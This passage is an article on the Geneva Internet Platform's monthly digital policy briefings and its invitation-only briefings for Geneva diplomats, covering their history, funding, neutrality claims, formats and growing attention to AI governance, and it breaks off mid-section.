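# The Geneva Internet Platform's monthly digital policy briefings and their coverage of AI

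## Why Geneva's diplomats were offered a briefing on digital policy

The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is a Swiss initiative that informs people who work on digital policy and brings them together, in Geneva and online. The Swiss foreign ministry and federal communications office started it in 2014. DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats, operates it. The GIP has briefed diplomats on recent events in digital policy in two formats. A numbered monthly briefing, open to anyone online, ran from February 2014 until at least June 2022. The GIP also holds invitation-only briefings for diplomats in Geneva, including one in March 2026 on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

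The diplomats work in permanent missions, which are states' offices at the United Nations and the other international organisations in a city. Mission staff attend the organisations' meetings, negotiate there and defend their government's positions. Fondation pour Genève's *Geneva, an international role* (2026) reports 186 missions and 42 international organisations in Geneva. The city also hosts some 6,500 conferences a year, including online and hybrid ones, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Geneva ecosystem* (2026). The missions employed 4,062 people in 2024, according to Global Challenges' *Figures on International Geneva* (2025), or about 22 for each of 183 states. Small missions presumably have fewer than that, since large states send large delegations. Diplo calls a diplomat whose portfolio includes digital and technology issues a "tech attaché", though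 the job is often less specialised than the title suggests. In a small mission, one diplomat may have to follow all digital issues along with many other subjects.

Digital questions reach Geneva's diplomats from many sources because no single body governs the internet. Governments argued over who should govern it at the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. As Kende recounts in *Internet Governance in International Geneva* (2020), some objected that ICANN, a private body under US oversight, ran the domain name system, but governments could not agree on an alternative and the arrangement stayed. A UN working group defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes by which governments, companies and civil society shape how the internet develops and how people use it. Kende extends this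 already broad definition to AI and other matters with no direct tie to the internet.

In Geneva, a digital policy issue usually goes to the organisation that already handles the older subject behind it. Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's founding director and the head of the GIP, gave examples in Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija* (2014). The World Trade Organization handles electronic commerce, the UN Human Rights Council online privacy, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) telecommunications, and the World Intellectual Property Organization intellectual property. Several bodies write technical standards. Kurbalija counted more than a hundred digital policy venues worldwide and thought that even the major players could not keep track of them all.

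He also said that more than half of all internet-related policy processes took place in Geneva, citing a study by his own organisation. Panellists at the GIP's launch a month earlier had used a similar figure, but for the share of organisations in the field with a base in Geneva, as Astruc reported in *Geneva Internet Platform Launches* (2014). Neither figure is reliable. The syllabus of a course that the GIP gave to mission diplomats that spring shows the range of subjects more clearly. Digital Watch's *Briefing for Geneva Permanent Missions* (2014) lists domain names, network neutrality, cybercrime, taxation, digital money, multilingualism, the digital divide and many others.

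Tereza Horejsova, then the GIP's coordinator, gave an example at the Internet Governance Forum (2015), the UN's annual meeting on the subject, held that year in Brazil. A new diplomat assigned to cybersecurity had come to the GIP for help. To get started, she wanted to know the one place where she could find out which treaties to study, what other instruments existed, and how to be sure of not missing an important event.

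Horejsova told the story to explain why the GIP had built Digital Watch, its online observatory of digital policy, which was then in its second month. The briefings met the same need for people who could spare an hour but had no time to browse. She argued this in the same talk, saying that diplomats in Geneva are busy and that internet governance is often only one of the many issues they cover.

### The Dubai conference and the Swiss plan

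In the same session in Brazil, Thomas Schneider, then deputy head of international affairs at the Swiss communications office, gave his account of why the Swiss government decided to pay for a briefing that would help small missions with these difficulties. He said the "catalyst experience" was a conference that went badly.

In December 2012, the ITU gathered almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states in Dubai for the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT). They had two weeks to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunication services. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012), delegates argued at length over whether the preamble should recognise a right of states to access international networks, because some held that human rights belong only to individuals. They settled the question by a vote. A clause on unsolicited bulk messages was more contentious.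 Several delegations feared that it would let the treaty cover content, so the conference added a sentence stating that the regulations do not address content. A non-binding resolution also gave all governments "an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance".

The United States rejected the result. *New telecom rules worry US* (DW, 2012) reported that its chief delegate, Terry Kramer, held that the treaty should not extend to internet governance or content. 89 states signed and 55 did not. Some of the 55 had refused outright, while others, according to the ITU's secretary-general, needed to consult their capitals first. The states that did not sign kept the 1988 treaty.

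Schneider remembered "a huge clash" between many industrialised countries and another large group. The captioner typed that group's name as "27 countries", most likely mishearing "G77", the negotiating bloc of developing countries. He said the Swiss were struck by how much of the argument rested on fears, half-knowledge and rumour rather than facts. People in Geneva mostly talked to others in their own silo and saw only part of the issue.

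This diagnosis is sympathetic but surely incomplete. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) describes a split between a US-led bloc that wanted a hands-off approach to the internet and a group, including Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East, that wanted more government oversight. Those governments would have disagreed even with perfect information. Delegates can learn from a briefing what a clause means and who wants it, which may prevent quarrels caused by misreading, but a briefing can do little to settle a dispute over power.

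Schneider added later in the session that the idea predated Dubai. It went back to 2011, when it was part of a Swiss strategy to become more visible in international discussions. That date fits Kurbalija's remark at the launch that people had been discussing the project for almost three years. Two men outside the ministries also contributed: Ruedi Noser, a member of the Swiss parliament, and Walter Steinlin, president of the federal commission for technology and innovation. Events in Dubai seem to have made the idea more urgent and given its existing backers a good argument for it.

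After the conference, Swiss officials consulted a "multistakeholder" group, one that includes government, business, civil society and technical people. They asked whether Switzerland, as host to so many of the organisations, should provide neutral information on what was happening where and why people held their positions. This led to the creation of a platform with three pillars.

The first pillar was in-person briefings and information meetings in Geneva. Schneider intended them for ambassadors, and especially for the staff of small missions from developing countries, who struggle to decide where to focus their time. Diplo had done this kind of work for years and, in his view, had a good reputation for it. The second pillar was an online portal where anyone, anywhere, could look up who was doing what. It became Digital Watch. The third was a physical "lab" in Geneva, a well-equipped room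 for meetings and new ideas that the Swiss private sector would fund. In late 2015 the lab was still a concept that needed funding.

Later descriptions of the pillars differ slightly. The Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP* lists a physical platform in Geneva, the observatory and a lab, which makes the briefings one of several activities of the physical platform. Digital Watch's more recent profile, *DiploFoundation*, lists only the platform and the observatory.

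Schneider said that the Swiss like to start with something small but reliable, and the GIP did start small. It held its first public briefing, a webinar, on 4 February 2014, two months before the official launch. Later that month it invited the permanent missions to hear about the spring course. The course combined online classes with a lunch every Thursday and cost €1,000, with some scholarships for participants from developing countries. Twenty diplomats enrolled. The launch on 8 April drew over 130 diplomats and professionals, by the GIP's count in Digital Watch's *[Briefing #4] Internet governance in April 2014* (2014).

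### Swiss money and the claim to neutrality

The two federal bodies that founded the GIP also fund it. In May 2014 Kurbalija put their contribution at less than half a million Swiss francs a year and said Diplo also gave significant support in kind. According to the ITU's entry on the project, the original steering committee also included the University of Geneva, the board of the federal institutes of technology, and DCAF, a Geneva centre concerned with democratic control of armed forces. The present committee consists of the foreign ministry, the communications office and the canton of Geneva, all Swiss public authorities.

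Diplo is older and much larger than the GIP. The governments of Malta and Switzerland established it in 2002 as an independent non-profit foundation to help small and developing states take part effectively in international negotiations. It teaches courses, mostly online, and carries out projects for a range of funders. Its income for all its work, including the GIP, was about €3.1 million in 2024, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

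Switzerland pays, and Diplo decides what goes into the briefings and onto the website. Those involved describe the result as neutral. Schneider told the session in Brazil that the GIP was a service from a host country and was not there to convey Swiss positions or lobby for them. Digital Watch was also backed by the Internet Society, an advocacy organisation for the internet's users and engineers. Horejsova said that neither it nor Switzerland had ever discussed with her team how to present information. Kurbalija called fundraising delicate because the GIP could not accept money with "any strings attached".

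These statements all come from people who fund or run the GIP, though they are clear, and Horejsova's is specific enough that somebody could have contradicted it. The claim in *About GIP* that "the majority of global actors" recognise the platform as a place where different views can be heard also comes from the GIP's own side. The page cites no survey or list of those actors.

There are also reasons to ask what the neutrality covers. Diplo's board includes representatives of its founding governments, and its chairman is a former Swiss ambassador. The 2024 annual report lists Schneider among Diplo's lecturers and fellows. At Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2015), Horejsova was asked what Diplo would do with more money, and answered that this depended on project funding, which "directs our future in a way", though Diplo still insisted on being very neutral. In the 2024 report, Diplo calls the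 GIP a "trusted and neutral space" and, in the next paragraph, credits it with contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals. Swiss officials were open about this early on. When they presented the GIP in Bern in March 2015, one ambassador's slot was titled "GIP a showcase of Swiss multilateral diplomacy", according to the programme reproduced in Digital Watch's *Geneva Internet Platform* (2015).

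Switzerland's goal of making Geneva a centre of digital diplomacy probably doesn't conflict much with the briefings' neutrality, since a briefing that diplomats suspected of pushing a Swiss line would do nothing for that goal. On encryption or e-commerce, Switzerland gains more from a reputation for fairness than from a slanted summary. The exception is any question about where governments should negotiate. Switzerland has an obvious interest in the answer being Geneva, so a diplomat might reasonably listen to the GIP more carefully on that subject.

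A different complaint appeared under Astruc's report the day after its publication. A reader who signed as R Tayob praised Diplo's work but thought neutrality was the wrong aim. Tayob argued that rich and poor countries had fought for years over control of the internet's core resources, that the rich ones had won, and that the new platform "needs to sort out its values and politics". This is one reader's angry comment, but it raises a problem that Schneider and Horejsova's assurances don't address, which is that an accurate account of a dispute can still suit the side that is content with how things stand.

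### What the briefings have been called

Both formats have changed names. The public one began as the "Geneva Briefing on Internet Governance". The GIP advertised it under that name in Digital Watch's *[Briefing #3] Internet governance in March 2014* (2014), promising to tell diplomats "what to follow, when to follow it, and how to follow it". By June 2021 the name was "Digital Watch Internet Governance Briefing"; eTrade for all's *Internet governance in June 2021* (2021), an announcement on a site about digital trade and development, used it. Individual editions usually had a number and a month as their title, but some later ones took their titles from the news. One of these was the Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #86] Africa at the forefront* (2022), from June 2022, the latest known edition in the numbered series.

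The invitation-only briefings have gone by more than one name. eTrade for all's *Tech attache briefing* (2024), on the September 2024 session, uses one name in its title and "digital governance briefings for Geneva diplomats" in its text. eTrade for all's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) describes the March 2026 session as one of a regular series for diplomats at permanent missions and delegations who follow digital policy. Diplo calls the attendees the Tech Attachés Circle.

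A number in the title therefore indicates the public briefing, and the word "attaché" indicates the closed one. The briefing numbers are easy to confuse with those of the monthly Digital Watch newsletter, which is numbered separately. Issue 86 of the newsletter came out in February 2024, some twenty months after briefing no. 86.

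## How the public monthly briefing was run

Around 2016 the Geneva Internet Platform described Digital Watch as having three parts: the online observatory, a monthly newsletter and the public monthly briefing. All three drew on the same news, which a team of curators collected.

In a 2015 talk at the Internet Governance Forum, Horejsova said that people, not software, chose every update, event and legal instrument on the site. They drew on academic publications, the press, social media and conference sessions, and posted something on each issue at least once a week. At the same session, the GIP and the Internet Society invited applications for assistant curators, who would add regional news. Candidates took four training webinars in March and April 2016 before the final selection, and the GIP recruited again in early 2017. By 2019 the team was analysing "hundreds of developments" a month,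 according to Digital Watch's *Newsletter Issue 41, June 2019* (2019).

The curators filed the news under Diplo's list of issues, which had 42 entries in 2015. Diplo groups these issues into "baskets", and DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists seven: technology and infrastructure, cybersecurity, legal, economic, human rights, development and sociocultural.

The team used a much shorter list for the monthly summary. In 2019 it had nine headings, including security, digital rights, net neutrality, new technologies and "global IG architecture", which covers the bodies and processes of internet governance. It wasn't always obvious where an item belonged. In June 2019 the editors put privacy complaints against Google under digital rights, but put Chinese draft rules on children's personal data under security, along with US lawsuits alleging that Amazon's Echo speaker recorded children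 without consent.

The team then marked each heading as increasing, the same or decreasing in relevance, and called the result the barometer. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Internet Governance Barometer (July–August 2019)* (2019) defines relevance as an issue's presence in public policy debate compared with the previous month. The barometer therefore tracked only the direction in which attention was moving, so an issue that dominated debate for half a year could be marked "same relevance" throughout.

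Horejsova introduced the barometer as a way to "play around a bit" with trends. Neither she nor the published sheets gave a count or a threshold, so the ratings were probably the editors' judgement. In June 2019 the editors marked seven of the nine headings as increasing, which gave diplomats little help in deciding what to follow. Only net neutrality went down. The newsletter's single item under that heading reported an argument by the chairman of the US telecoms regulator that internet speeds had risen since the country repealed its net neutrality rules. The ratings are more informative over several months. The same issue compared the ratings from January to June, and the editors concluded that security, the internet economy and advanced technologies had become more relevant month by month.

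The audience usually saw the barometer before the newsletter came out. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Internet Governance Barometer (September 2018)* (2018), the team presented that month's ratings at the briefing on 25 September and planned the newsletter for the 30th. The barometer had been renamed the Digital Policy Barometer by April 2022, when the platform promised one "as always" at briefing no. 84.

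### The hour

The Geneva Internet Platform's *Briefings* page describes a typical session as having three twenty-minute parts. The GIP's experts reviewed the main global developments, the audience asked questions and commented, and contributors from around the world summarised developments in their regions. Attendance was free, but people had to register, and the GIP e-mailed them the link a few hours before the start.

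The schedule has no separate slot for the month ahead, though the presenters covered it from the beginning. The Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #7] Internet governance in July and August 2014* (2014) advertised a review of the previous month and a look at the events planned for the next. The January edition was traditionally about predictions for the year. In June 2018 the team reviewed that year's predictions for changes in prominence, a gentler test than whether they had come true. The Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #46] Internet governance in June 2018* (2018) reported that several were unchanged while others had "increased or decreased in prominence".

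The GIP put the session online afterwards. For briefing no. 32, in February 2017, it published a recording, a written digest, the newsletter and the barometer, so a diplomat who missed the hour-long session could catch up with a few minutes of reading.

Most of the presenters worked for Diplo. Stephanie Borg Psaila led briefing no. 56 in June 2019 as interim director of both Diplo and the GIP. By November she was Diplo's director for digital policy and the editor of Digital Watch, and she also led that month's briefing, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #60] Internet governance in November 2019* (2019). Vladimir Radunović, director of cybersecurity and e-diplomacy programmes, and Marília Maciel, senior researcher in digital policy, joined her both times. For the June 2021 briefing, the Internet Society's *WEBCAST TODAY* (2021) lists six people from Diplo, including Borg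 Psaila, Radunović and Kurbalija, and four regional reporters.

### Changes of format

In 2014 the GIP held the briefing on the first Tuesday of the month at 13:00 Geneva time. It was mainly a webinar, but by September people in Geneva could also attend in person. That month's edition came live from the Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul. By November 2015 the GIP had moved the briefing to the last Tuesday, which suits a review of the month better. People could join online or at the GIP's office in the World Meteorological Organization building.

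The GIP held its monthly briefing ten times a year. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) gives the dates of that year's briefings, which ran monthly from January to November, with July and August combined and none in December. The numbering fits the same pattern over a longer period. No. 26 was in June 2016, no. 46 in June 2018, no. 56 in June 2019 and no. 86 in June 2022, so the GIP seems not to have missed an edition in those six years.

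The main new feature of 2016 was local hubs, places outside Geneva where people could follow the briefing together and contribute news from their region. The Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #25] Internet governance in May 2016* (2016) lists hubs in Rio de Janeiro, Tunis and Jakarta. A university centre hosted the Rio hub, and the Tunis hub met at the Tunisian Internet Agency. By October a fourth hub, for South Eastern Europe, was meeting at Diplo's centre in Belgrade.

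The hubs did not always take part live. The Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #32] Internet governance in February 2017* (2017) shows that the Rio hub met five days before the briefing of 28 February 2017 and supplied a video, possibly because the 28th was Carnival Tuesday. Tunis also supplied a video. The announcement for June 2018 named no hubs. A year later, individual reporters gave the regional updates, and in 2020 they recorded them on video. The GIP had wanted the hubs to encourage lasting discussion in local communities, but only a short news bulletin from each region remained.

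The briefing also moved fully online before the pandemic. People could still attend the June 2018 session in Geneva in person, but the GIP advertised the June 2019 session as online only, though at that session it announced a separate in-person review of the half-year.

By June 2021 people could join on Zoom or watch live on YouTube and Facebook, and the start had moved to 14:00 Geneva time. In 2022 the briefing was turning from a survey of the month into a discussion of one or two subjects. The titles changed as well, and the GIP called the February edition "Standards in digital policy | Cybersecurity and humanitarian work". The March edition, the Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #83] Internet governance in March 2022* (2022), kept a plain title but was devoted to the digital side of the war in Ukraine. April's was about cyber relations between the United States and Russia and the UN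 talks on state behaviour in cyberspace, and May's was about online content and the fall in cryptocurrency prices.

### Briefing no. 56, June 2019

The Geneva Internet Platform's *[Briefing #56] Internet governance in June 2019* (2019) gives a full account of one session, held on 25 June 2019. Borg Psaila opened by listing a dozen events that had taken place or begun that month, including a G20 ministerial meeting on trade and the digital economy, the ITU Council and a session of the UN Human Rights Council.

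Kurbalija then presented the report of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, published on 10 June. Its recommendations covered the digital economy and society, human and institutional capacity, human rights, security, and how states and others cooperate on digital matters. He expected the UN to consult on them for six to ten months. Kurbalija was away from Diplo at the time, running the panel's secretariat. Few people could have explained the report better, but his role made him poorly placed to point out its weaknesses, and the GIP's account includes no criticism of it.

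Radunović covered security. He cited media reports that US Cyber Command had attacked Iranian computer systems that controlled missile launches, and that the United States was stepping up intrusions into Russia's power grid. He called the reports worrying because international agreements treat attacks on critical infrastructure as irresponsible. He also reported that a new UN working group on security in cyberspace, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, had met in New York and confirmed that it would decide by consensus.

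The briefing then covered three trends. Arvin Kamberi, Diplo's multimedia coordinator, explained Libra, a digital currency that Facebook and 27 partners had just announced. A basket of ordinary currencies would back it, and an association in Geneva would run it on a private network. Kamberi thought it could bring significant changes to banking but expected legal problems over the reserves and consumer protection. Maciel described how ten European cities had asked the European Commission for help with Airbnb and similar sites, which they blamed for pushing residents out of the housing market. Borg Psaila discussed the taxation of technology companies. G20 finance ministers wanted common rules by 2020, which she thought might be too ambitious, since similar attempts had stalled at the OECD and failed in the EU.

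Every topic the GIP recorded from the discussion was about Libra. Participants compared it with the payment services M-Pesa and WeChat, and asked whether it would reach people without bank accounts, undermine national currencies or make money laundering easier.

Borg Psaila also went through the meetings due in July and August, including UN talks on autonomous weapons and the G7 summit. The regional reports were brief:

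| Region | Reporter | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Jacob Odame Baiden | An agreement between Huawei and the African Union; a draft Ethiopian law opening telecoms to foreign companies |
| Asia | Amrita Choudhury | Partly automated cars on Japanese roads; Chinese drafts on children's data and cross-border transfers; a proposed Sri Lankan law on fake news |
| Middle East and North Africa | Noha Fathy | Internet shutdowns in Sudan; a human rights conference in Tunis |
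| Caribbean | Andre Edwards | A fibre-optic cable linking Grenada, St Lucia and St Vincent and the Grenadines; a new cyber insurance product |

Issue 41 of the newsletter came out on 17 July, about three weeks later. It led with the same three trends, and some of its sentences about Libra are nearly identical to those in the account of the briefing. Nine people contributed. Borg Psaila edited it and Kamberi was among the writers, but Radunović and Maciel were not.

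The newsletter included much that the one-hour briefing did not have time for. It had two pages on Libra's regulatory problems, links to sources, and diagrams of the three models that the UN panel had proposed for digital cooperation. One model would strengthen the existing Internet Governance Forum, another would build networks to draft voluntary norms, and the third would set up discussion tracks that reported to an annual meeting. The newsletter was also more precise in places. For example, the account of the briefing called Facebook's partners companies, while the newsletter noted that some were non-profit organisations.

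The newsletter was slower than the live briefing. An issue published on 17 July described a US Senate hearing on Libra as "already set for 16 July". The live briefing was much better for fast-moving news, and diplomats could ask questions there.

### The end of the numbered series

The latest known edition is no. 86, which the Geneva Internet Platform's *Past Events* page dates to 28 June 2022. It covered Africa's role in digital policy and the claim that a Google AI system had become sentient. On the usual schedule, no. 87 would have followed at the end of August, but the page lists no numbered briefing from July through most of November. On 25 October, the last Tuesday of that month, it lists a discussion in Geneva about the planned Global Digital Compact instead.

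Diplo's annual report for 2023 does not make clear whether the public monthly briefings were still running. It describes Digital Watch as producing "monthly briefings and newsletters", but its itemised list of the year's work includes only ten monthly newsletters, 47 weekly ones and eight briefings for the Tech Attachés Circle. The 2020 report had listed every edition of the public briefing by date. Most likely the series had ended by 2023 and the phrase was left from earlier years. There is no known announcement of an end date or a reason.

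The GIP was still following the news month by month in December 2022, when Digital Watch's *DW Newsletter December 2022* (2022) carried a barometer. Other products may have replaced the briefing. Diplo had started a weekly digest in September 2020 because its readers needed news more often than once a month, and it added short videos in April 2023. Diplomats in Geneva also had the invitation-only briefings, one of which reviewed the year in digital policy in December 2023.

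## The invitation-only briefings as a meeting point for diplomats

The GIP's other format is only for diplomats, and it invites those who follow digital policy at the permanent missions and delegations in Geneva, whether or not they have the title of tech attaché. In its profile on Digital Watch, Diplo describes sessions in which its in-house experts analyse the latest negotiations and diplomats have space "to ask questions and form opinions". The notice on eTrade for all for the 19 March 2026 event lists one expert, Diplo's Sorina Teleanu, and describes the event as in person. The known notices from 2025 name no speaker and give no address, but the meetings probably take place at the GIP's office, where the group met in 2020.

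Diplo's July 2024 announcement, *Mid-Year Tech Attaches Briefing*, illustrates the service. UN negotiators were about to release a new draft of the Global Digital Compact, and the organisers promised to do their best to read it before the meeting and point out the main changes if it came out in time. This could help diplomats at small missions, who may not have time to compare the drafts themselves.

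The GIP could brief diplomats by webcast, but they can say more in an invitation-only meeting. A diplomat who asked a basic question at the public briefing did so in front of strangers and, because it was recorded, possibly their own ministry. A question about a draft can also reveal a government's doubts. Both kinds of question are easier to ask among colleagues, and diplomats can find out afterwards who else dislikes a paragraph. According to eTrade for all, the December 2025 session was a short briefing followed by a "light cocktail", so the organisers clearly care about the social side. However, the notices don't promise confidentiality, and we can only guess how frankly people speak.

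Because the meetings are closed, nobody outside can check whether the experts described a dispute fairly, which matters for an organisation that relies so much on its reputation for neutrality. Companies and civil society also miss the discussion. In its report for 2024, DiploFoundation credits the Tech Attachés Circle with strengthening Geneva's "multistakeholder environment", an odd claim for meetings that only diplomats can attend.

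### How the Circle began

The GIP briefed mission staff for years before it named the group. Its *Diplomatic Staff Briefing on Internet Governance and Digital Policy* (2016) advertised one such session, a one-hour lunchtime briefing held on 20 September 2016, to people who had recently moved to Geneva or were new to digital policy.

DiploFoundation's report for 2020 contains the earliest known account of the Circle itself, but it is inconsistent about when the Circle began. The list of the year's highlights calls the Circle new, while a later page describes "renewed dynamism" in the autumn, which implies that it already existed. A pattern of meetings is visible from that autumn.

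During the pandemic, Diplo noticed that diplomats missed meeting face to face, so it tried very small events that complied with the health rules. Up to five people came to the GIP's office and others joined online. Diplo held two series of three meetings each. In the first, on AI, diplomats used a speech generator to see how such a system works and how human and artificial intelligence complement each other. The second was on e-commerce, and Diplo planned a third on technical standards.

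Diplo concluded that these meetings produced better discussion and networking than larger ones, and called the approach "exclusivity by necessity". It also reported "huge interest", with every place filled immediately, but there were only five places, so this is limited evidence of demand.

The same report mentions plans to bring in more diplomats, especially from small and developing states. DiploFoundation's report for 2023 repeats the aim, focusing on developing and least-developed countries, and the 2024 report again stresses small and developing states. None of the three gives the number of such states that take part. The aim also conflicts somewhat with the lesson of 2020, because a group that works well when small will work less well as it grows.

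### How often it meets

Diplo's profile describes the briefings for Geneva diplomats as monthly. Its annual reports show something less frequent:

| Year | Briefings listed | Months with a briefing | Months without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | February, March, May, June, October, November (two), December | January, April, July, August, September |
| 2024 | 8 | January, February, April, May, July, September, October, December | March, June, August, November |

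The 2024 list begins with "such as", so it may be incomplete. It is also imperfect, since it dates one meeting to 7 September, a Saturday.

The Circle met about once every six weeks, but Diplo's events for these diplomats were closer to monthly overall. Diplo also held a separate dialogue on digital governance in March 2024 and the last session of a course on new technologies in June, which left only August and November without an event. A diplomat invited to all of these events might well have thought of them as monthly.

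Diplo also counts "more than 60 briefings and consultations" by the GIP in 2024. This figure has little to do with the Circle. It appears in a different part of the report, after a list that includes a public event, technical briefings and consultations with missions, and it is unclear whether the total includes the eight Circle meetings. The 2023 total was over 65, of which more than 40 were bilateral meetings with senior people from international organisations, governments, business associations and universities. Many of the others were briefings that missions or delegations had requested. These totals show that the GIP's staff are busy and that people want to talk to them, but they don't measure how often a group of diplomats met.

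The series continued after 2024. Known public notices list briefings on 16 April, 28 May and 18 December 2025, and in March 2026. There may have been others, so the gaps between these dates don't show that the briefings became less frequent.

### Evidence of their value

The meetings are regular, but Diplo has published only dates and topics for the Circle, not attendance figures or a list of missions. It does publish attendance figures for other events. According to the 2023 report, it trained 48 diplomats from 38 countries in New York in June 2023, and another 38 from 33 countries in December. Germany and the United Kingdom paid for those courses, and funders of one-off projects often want a head count. The Circle is part of the GIP's ordinary work, which may be why nobody has published one for it. Publishing one would be easy, and even a yearly total of missions, without names, would show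 whether small states were attending.

Diplo called the feedback in 2020 "very positive" and wrote in the 2024 report that the Circle played "a key role" in supporting diplomats. Neither report quotes a diplomat on the subject or describes a case where a briefing changed what a mission did. No attendee is known to have published an account of the briefings.

In a report on its digital policy from 2018 to 2023, the canton of Geneva called the GIP a key organisation, according to Diplo's summary, *Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) recognised as ‘key organisation’*. One reason the canton gave was that the GIP trains diplomats in digital issues debated at the ITU and other organisations. This is some evidence that officials who know the GIP well think it does useful work. But the canton sits on the GIP's steering committee, and it also praised the GIP for promoting Geneva. The summary doesn't mention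 the Circle.

Kende is a more independent source, although the foundation that commissioned his study exists to support International Geneva. He wrote that the GIP played an important role in bringing institutions together and telling the community what was happening. His study came out in September 2020, just as the small meetings were starting, and the monthly briefings he mentioned were the public ones.

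Kende's interviews indirectly support the case for the Circle. Several experts told him that Geneva's organisations worked in silos and that much of their cooperation was informal and depended on personal connections. He also found it was sometimes hard to work out which organisations were doing relevant work on digital issues. If so, a newly arrived diplomat needs to know people as much as documents, and seeing the same colleagues eight times a year should help. I expect this is the main benefit for regular attendees, but nobody has measured it.

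### What else a mission can attend

Diplomats need more time than a briefing allows to understand a technology itself, rather than the negotiations about it. Diplo's Policy Meets Tech series offered longer sessions to missions of small and developing countries from September 2023 to June 2024, with support from the US mission in Geneva. After a launch event, the sessions covered internet technology, AI, cryptography, virtual reality, quantum computing and satellites. The AI session on 21 November 2023 lasted three hours, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. Technical experts explained how each technology worked and its limits, and Diplo's policy team helped connect this to standards and foreign policy. Diplo reported high ratings and strong interest in something similar, but the project ended on schedule.

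As an alternative, a permanent mission can ask to host a session in the ITU's *Demystifying Digital series*. Past subjects include the metaverse, quantum technology and how the internet works, and Diplo is listed beside a session on satellites. The series suits a mission that wants one subject explained, perhaps before a particular meeting. A diplomat would do better to look elsewhere for an account of what the ITU's own role should be, which governments disputed in Dubai.

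Trade delegates have had more specialised training. In 2024 Diplo and the International Trade Centre, a UN agency in Geneva, ran two courses on digital commerce, each with around 20 participants. The first was online, for developing-country negotiators based in Geneva and in their capitals. The second combined online study with sessions in Geneva. Diplo's general online courses are even more in-depth, but they usually last four or eight weeks and require at least five to seven hours of study a week, which is a lot for someone already covering several organisations.

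In March 2024, Diplo also held a dialogue, supported by the UK mission, that was closer to the Circle's format but had published rules on who could attend. Diplo's *Global digital governance* (2024) limited attendance to 40 delegates, reserved half the seats for least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and warned that each mission might get only one seat. Diplomats debated both in small groups and as a full group, guided by Diplo's experts. The Circle could adopt a similar quota, which would be a much firmer commitment to small states than a general aim of inclusion.

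Diplomats can meet people from outside diplomacy at public debates. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Tech Diplomacy Talks* (2024) describes a series of panels that the institute and several partners, including the city's diplomatic club, started in September 2024 with a discussion of trust in AI. The Geneva Internet Platform also offers individual consultations, which may be enough for a diplomat with one specific problem.

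The Circle's advantage over these is that it can follow a negotiation from the first draft to the result, while most of the others teach a subject once.

### Is Geneva losing ground?

Geneva's usefulness for following digital policy depends partly on where governments negotiate. In 2020 Kende warned that the UN's growing interest in digital issues might move important processes to New York. Two UN groups on state behaviour in cyberspace were already based there, and he thought the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum might follow. He also found weaknesses in Geneva itself. Microsoft was the only internet company with a permanent policy presence in the city, and civil society groups specialising in the internet were based elsewhere, partly because Geneva is expensive.

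Several of the experts Kende interviewed replied that New York was more political and tended to work from the top down. They also argued that no other city had Geneva's depth of expertise or could deal with so many digital subjects together. Some interviewees, such as the Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva and a minister of the canton, had an obvious stake in the city's success. But Vinton Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for Google, also thought the UN seemed more cooperative and less political in Geneva than in New York. Kende called Geneva a natural home for internet governance but "not the designated home".

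Since then, New York has become more important, much as Kende feared. Ambassadors there led the talks on the Global Digital Compact. In 2025 governments met there to negotiate a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The WSIS+20 review also ended there, at the General Assembly, although the process it reviewed had begun in Geneva. The UN's efficiency drive, which the Circle discussed in May 2025, has made it less certain what UN agencies will do and where.

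The experts' reply is still somewhat persuasive, because expertise matters most after the negotiators have finished. When the General Assembly calls for work on standards, trade or human rights, much of that work goes to organisations in Geneva. Several Circle briefings have covered this handover, including one in October 2024 on what the compact meant for Geneva and the one in December 2025, the day after the General Assembly's meeting. Diplomats in Geneva don't see most of the bargaining in New York, so they have more need of someone to explain the results. The briefings could therefore become more useful to them even as Geneva loses influence.

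## How AI entered the agendas, and how far it took them over

AI was on the GIP's agenda by autumn 2020, when the small meetings included a series on it. On 28 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI was one of two main subjects at public briefing no. 86. That month, a Google engineer had told the press that LaMDA, the company's language model for conversation, was sentient, a claim Google rejected.

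In its announcement, the Geneva Internet Platform (2022) promised to go beyond the dispute about sentience and discuss the risks of bias and abuse and "various policy responses towards algorithms and AI". This made sense for an audience of officials, who couldn't settle whether a chatbot had feelings but might soon have to take a position on a law. AI probably got less than half an hour, though, because the experts also had to cover the other main subject, Africa's role in digital policy, and the rest of June's news.

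The news clearly influenced the choice of subject. A month earlier the main topics had included Elon Musk's bid for Twitter and the crash in cryptocurrency prices. Headlines have mattered much less in the invitation-only briefings, which mostly follow the UN's calendar.

### The invitation-only briefings in 2023 and 2024

None of the eight topics that DiploFoundation lists for the Tech Attachés Circle in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, includes AI. Three of the meetings were about human genome editing, outer space and neurotechnology. The other five were about UN processes and conferences or looked back over the year.

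Diplo was clearly paying attention to AI. Besides the three-hour session for diplomats that November, it added a section on AI to every topic page of Digital Watch, started a series of short videos on AI in August and hosted a week of discussions on AI and digital technologies in December. AI probably came up at the Circle too. The October meeting was on digital issues at the General Assembly, and the GIP had gone through governments' speeches at the Assembly that September and published an overview of what they said about AI.

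For most of 2023, Geneva's diplomats had no major UN text on AI to study. The Secretary-General appointed an AI Advisory Body in October, and it published an interim report in December. The Circle discussed that report in February 2024, at one of the eight meetings that DiploFoundation lists for the year:

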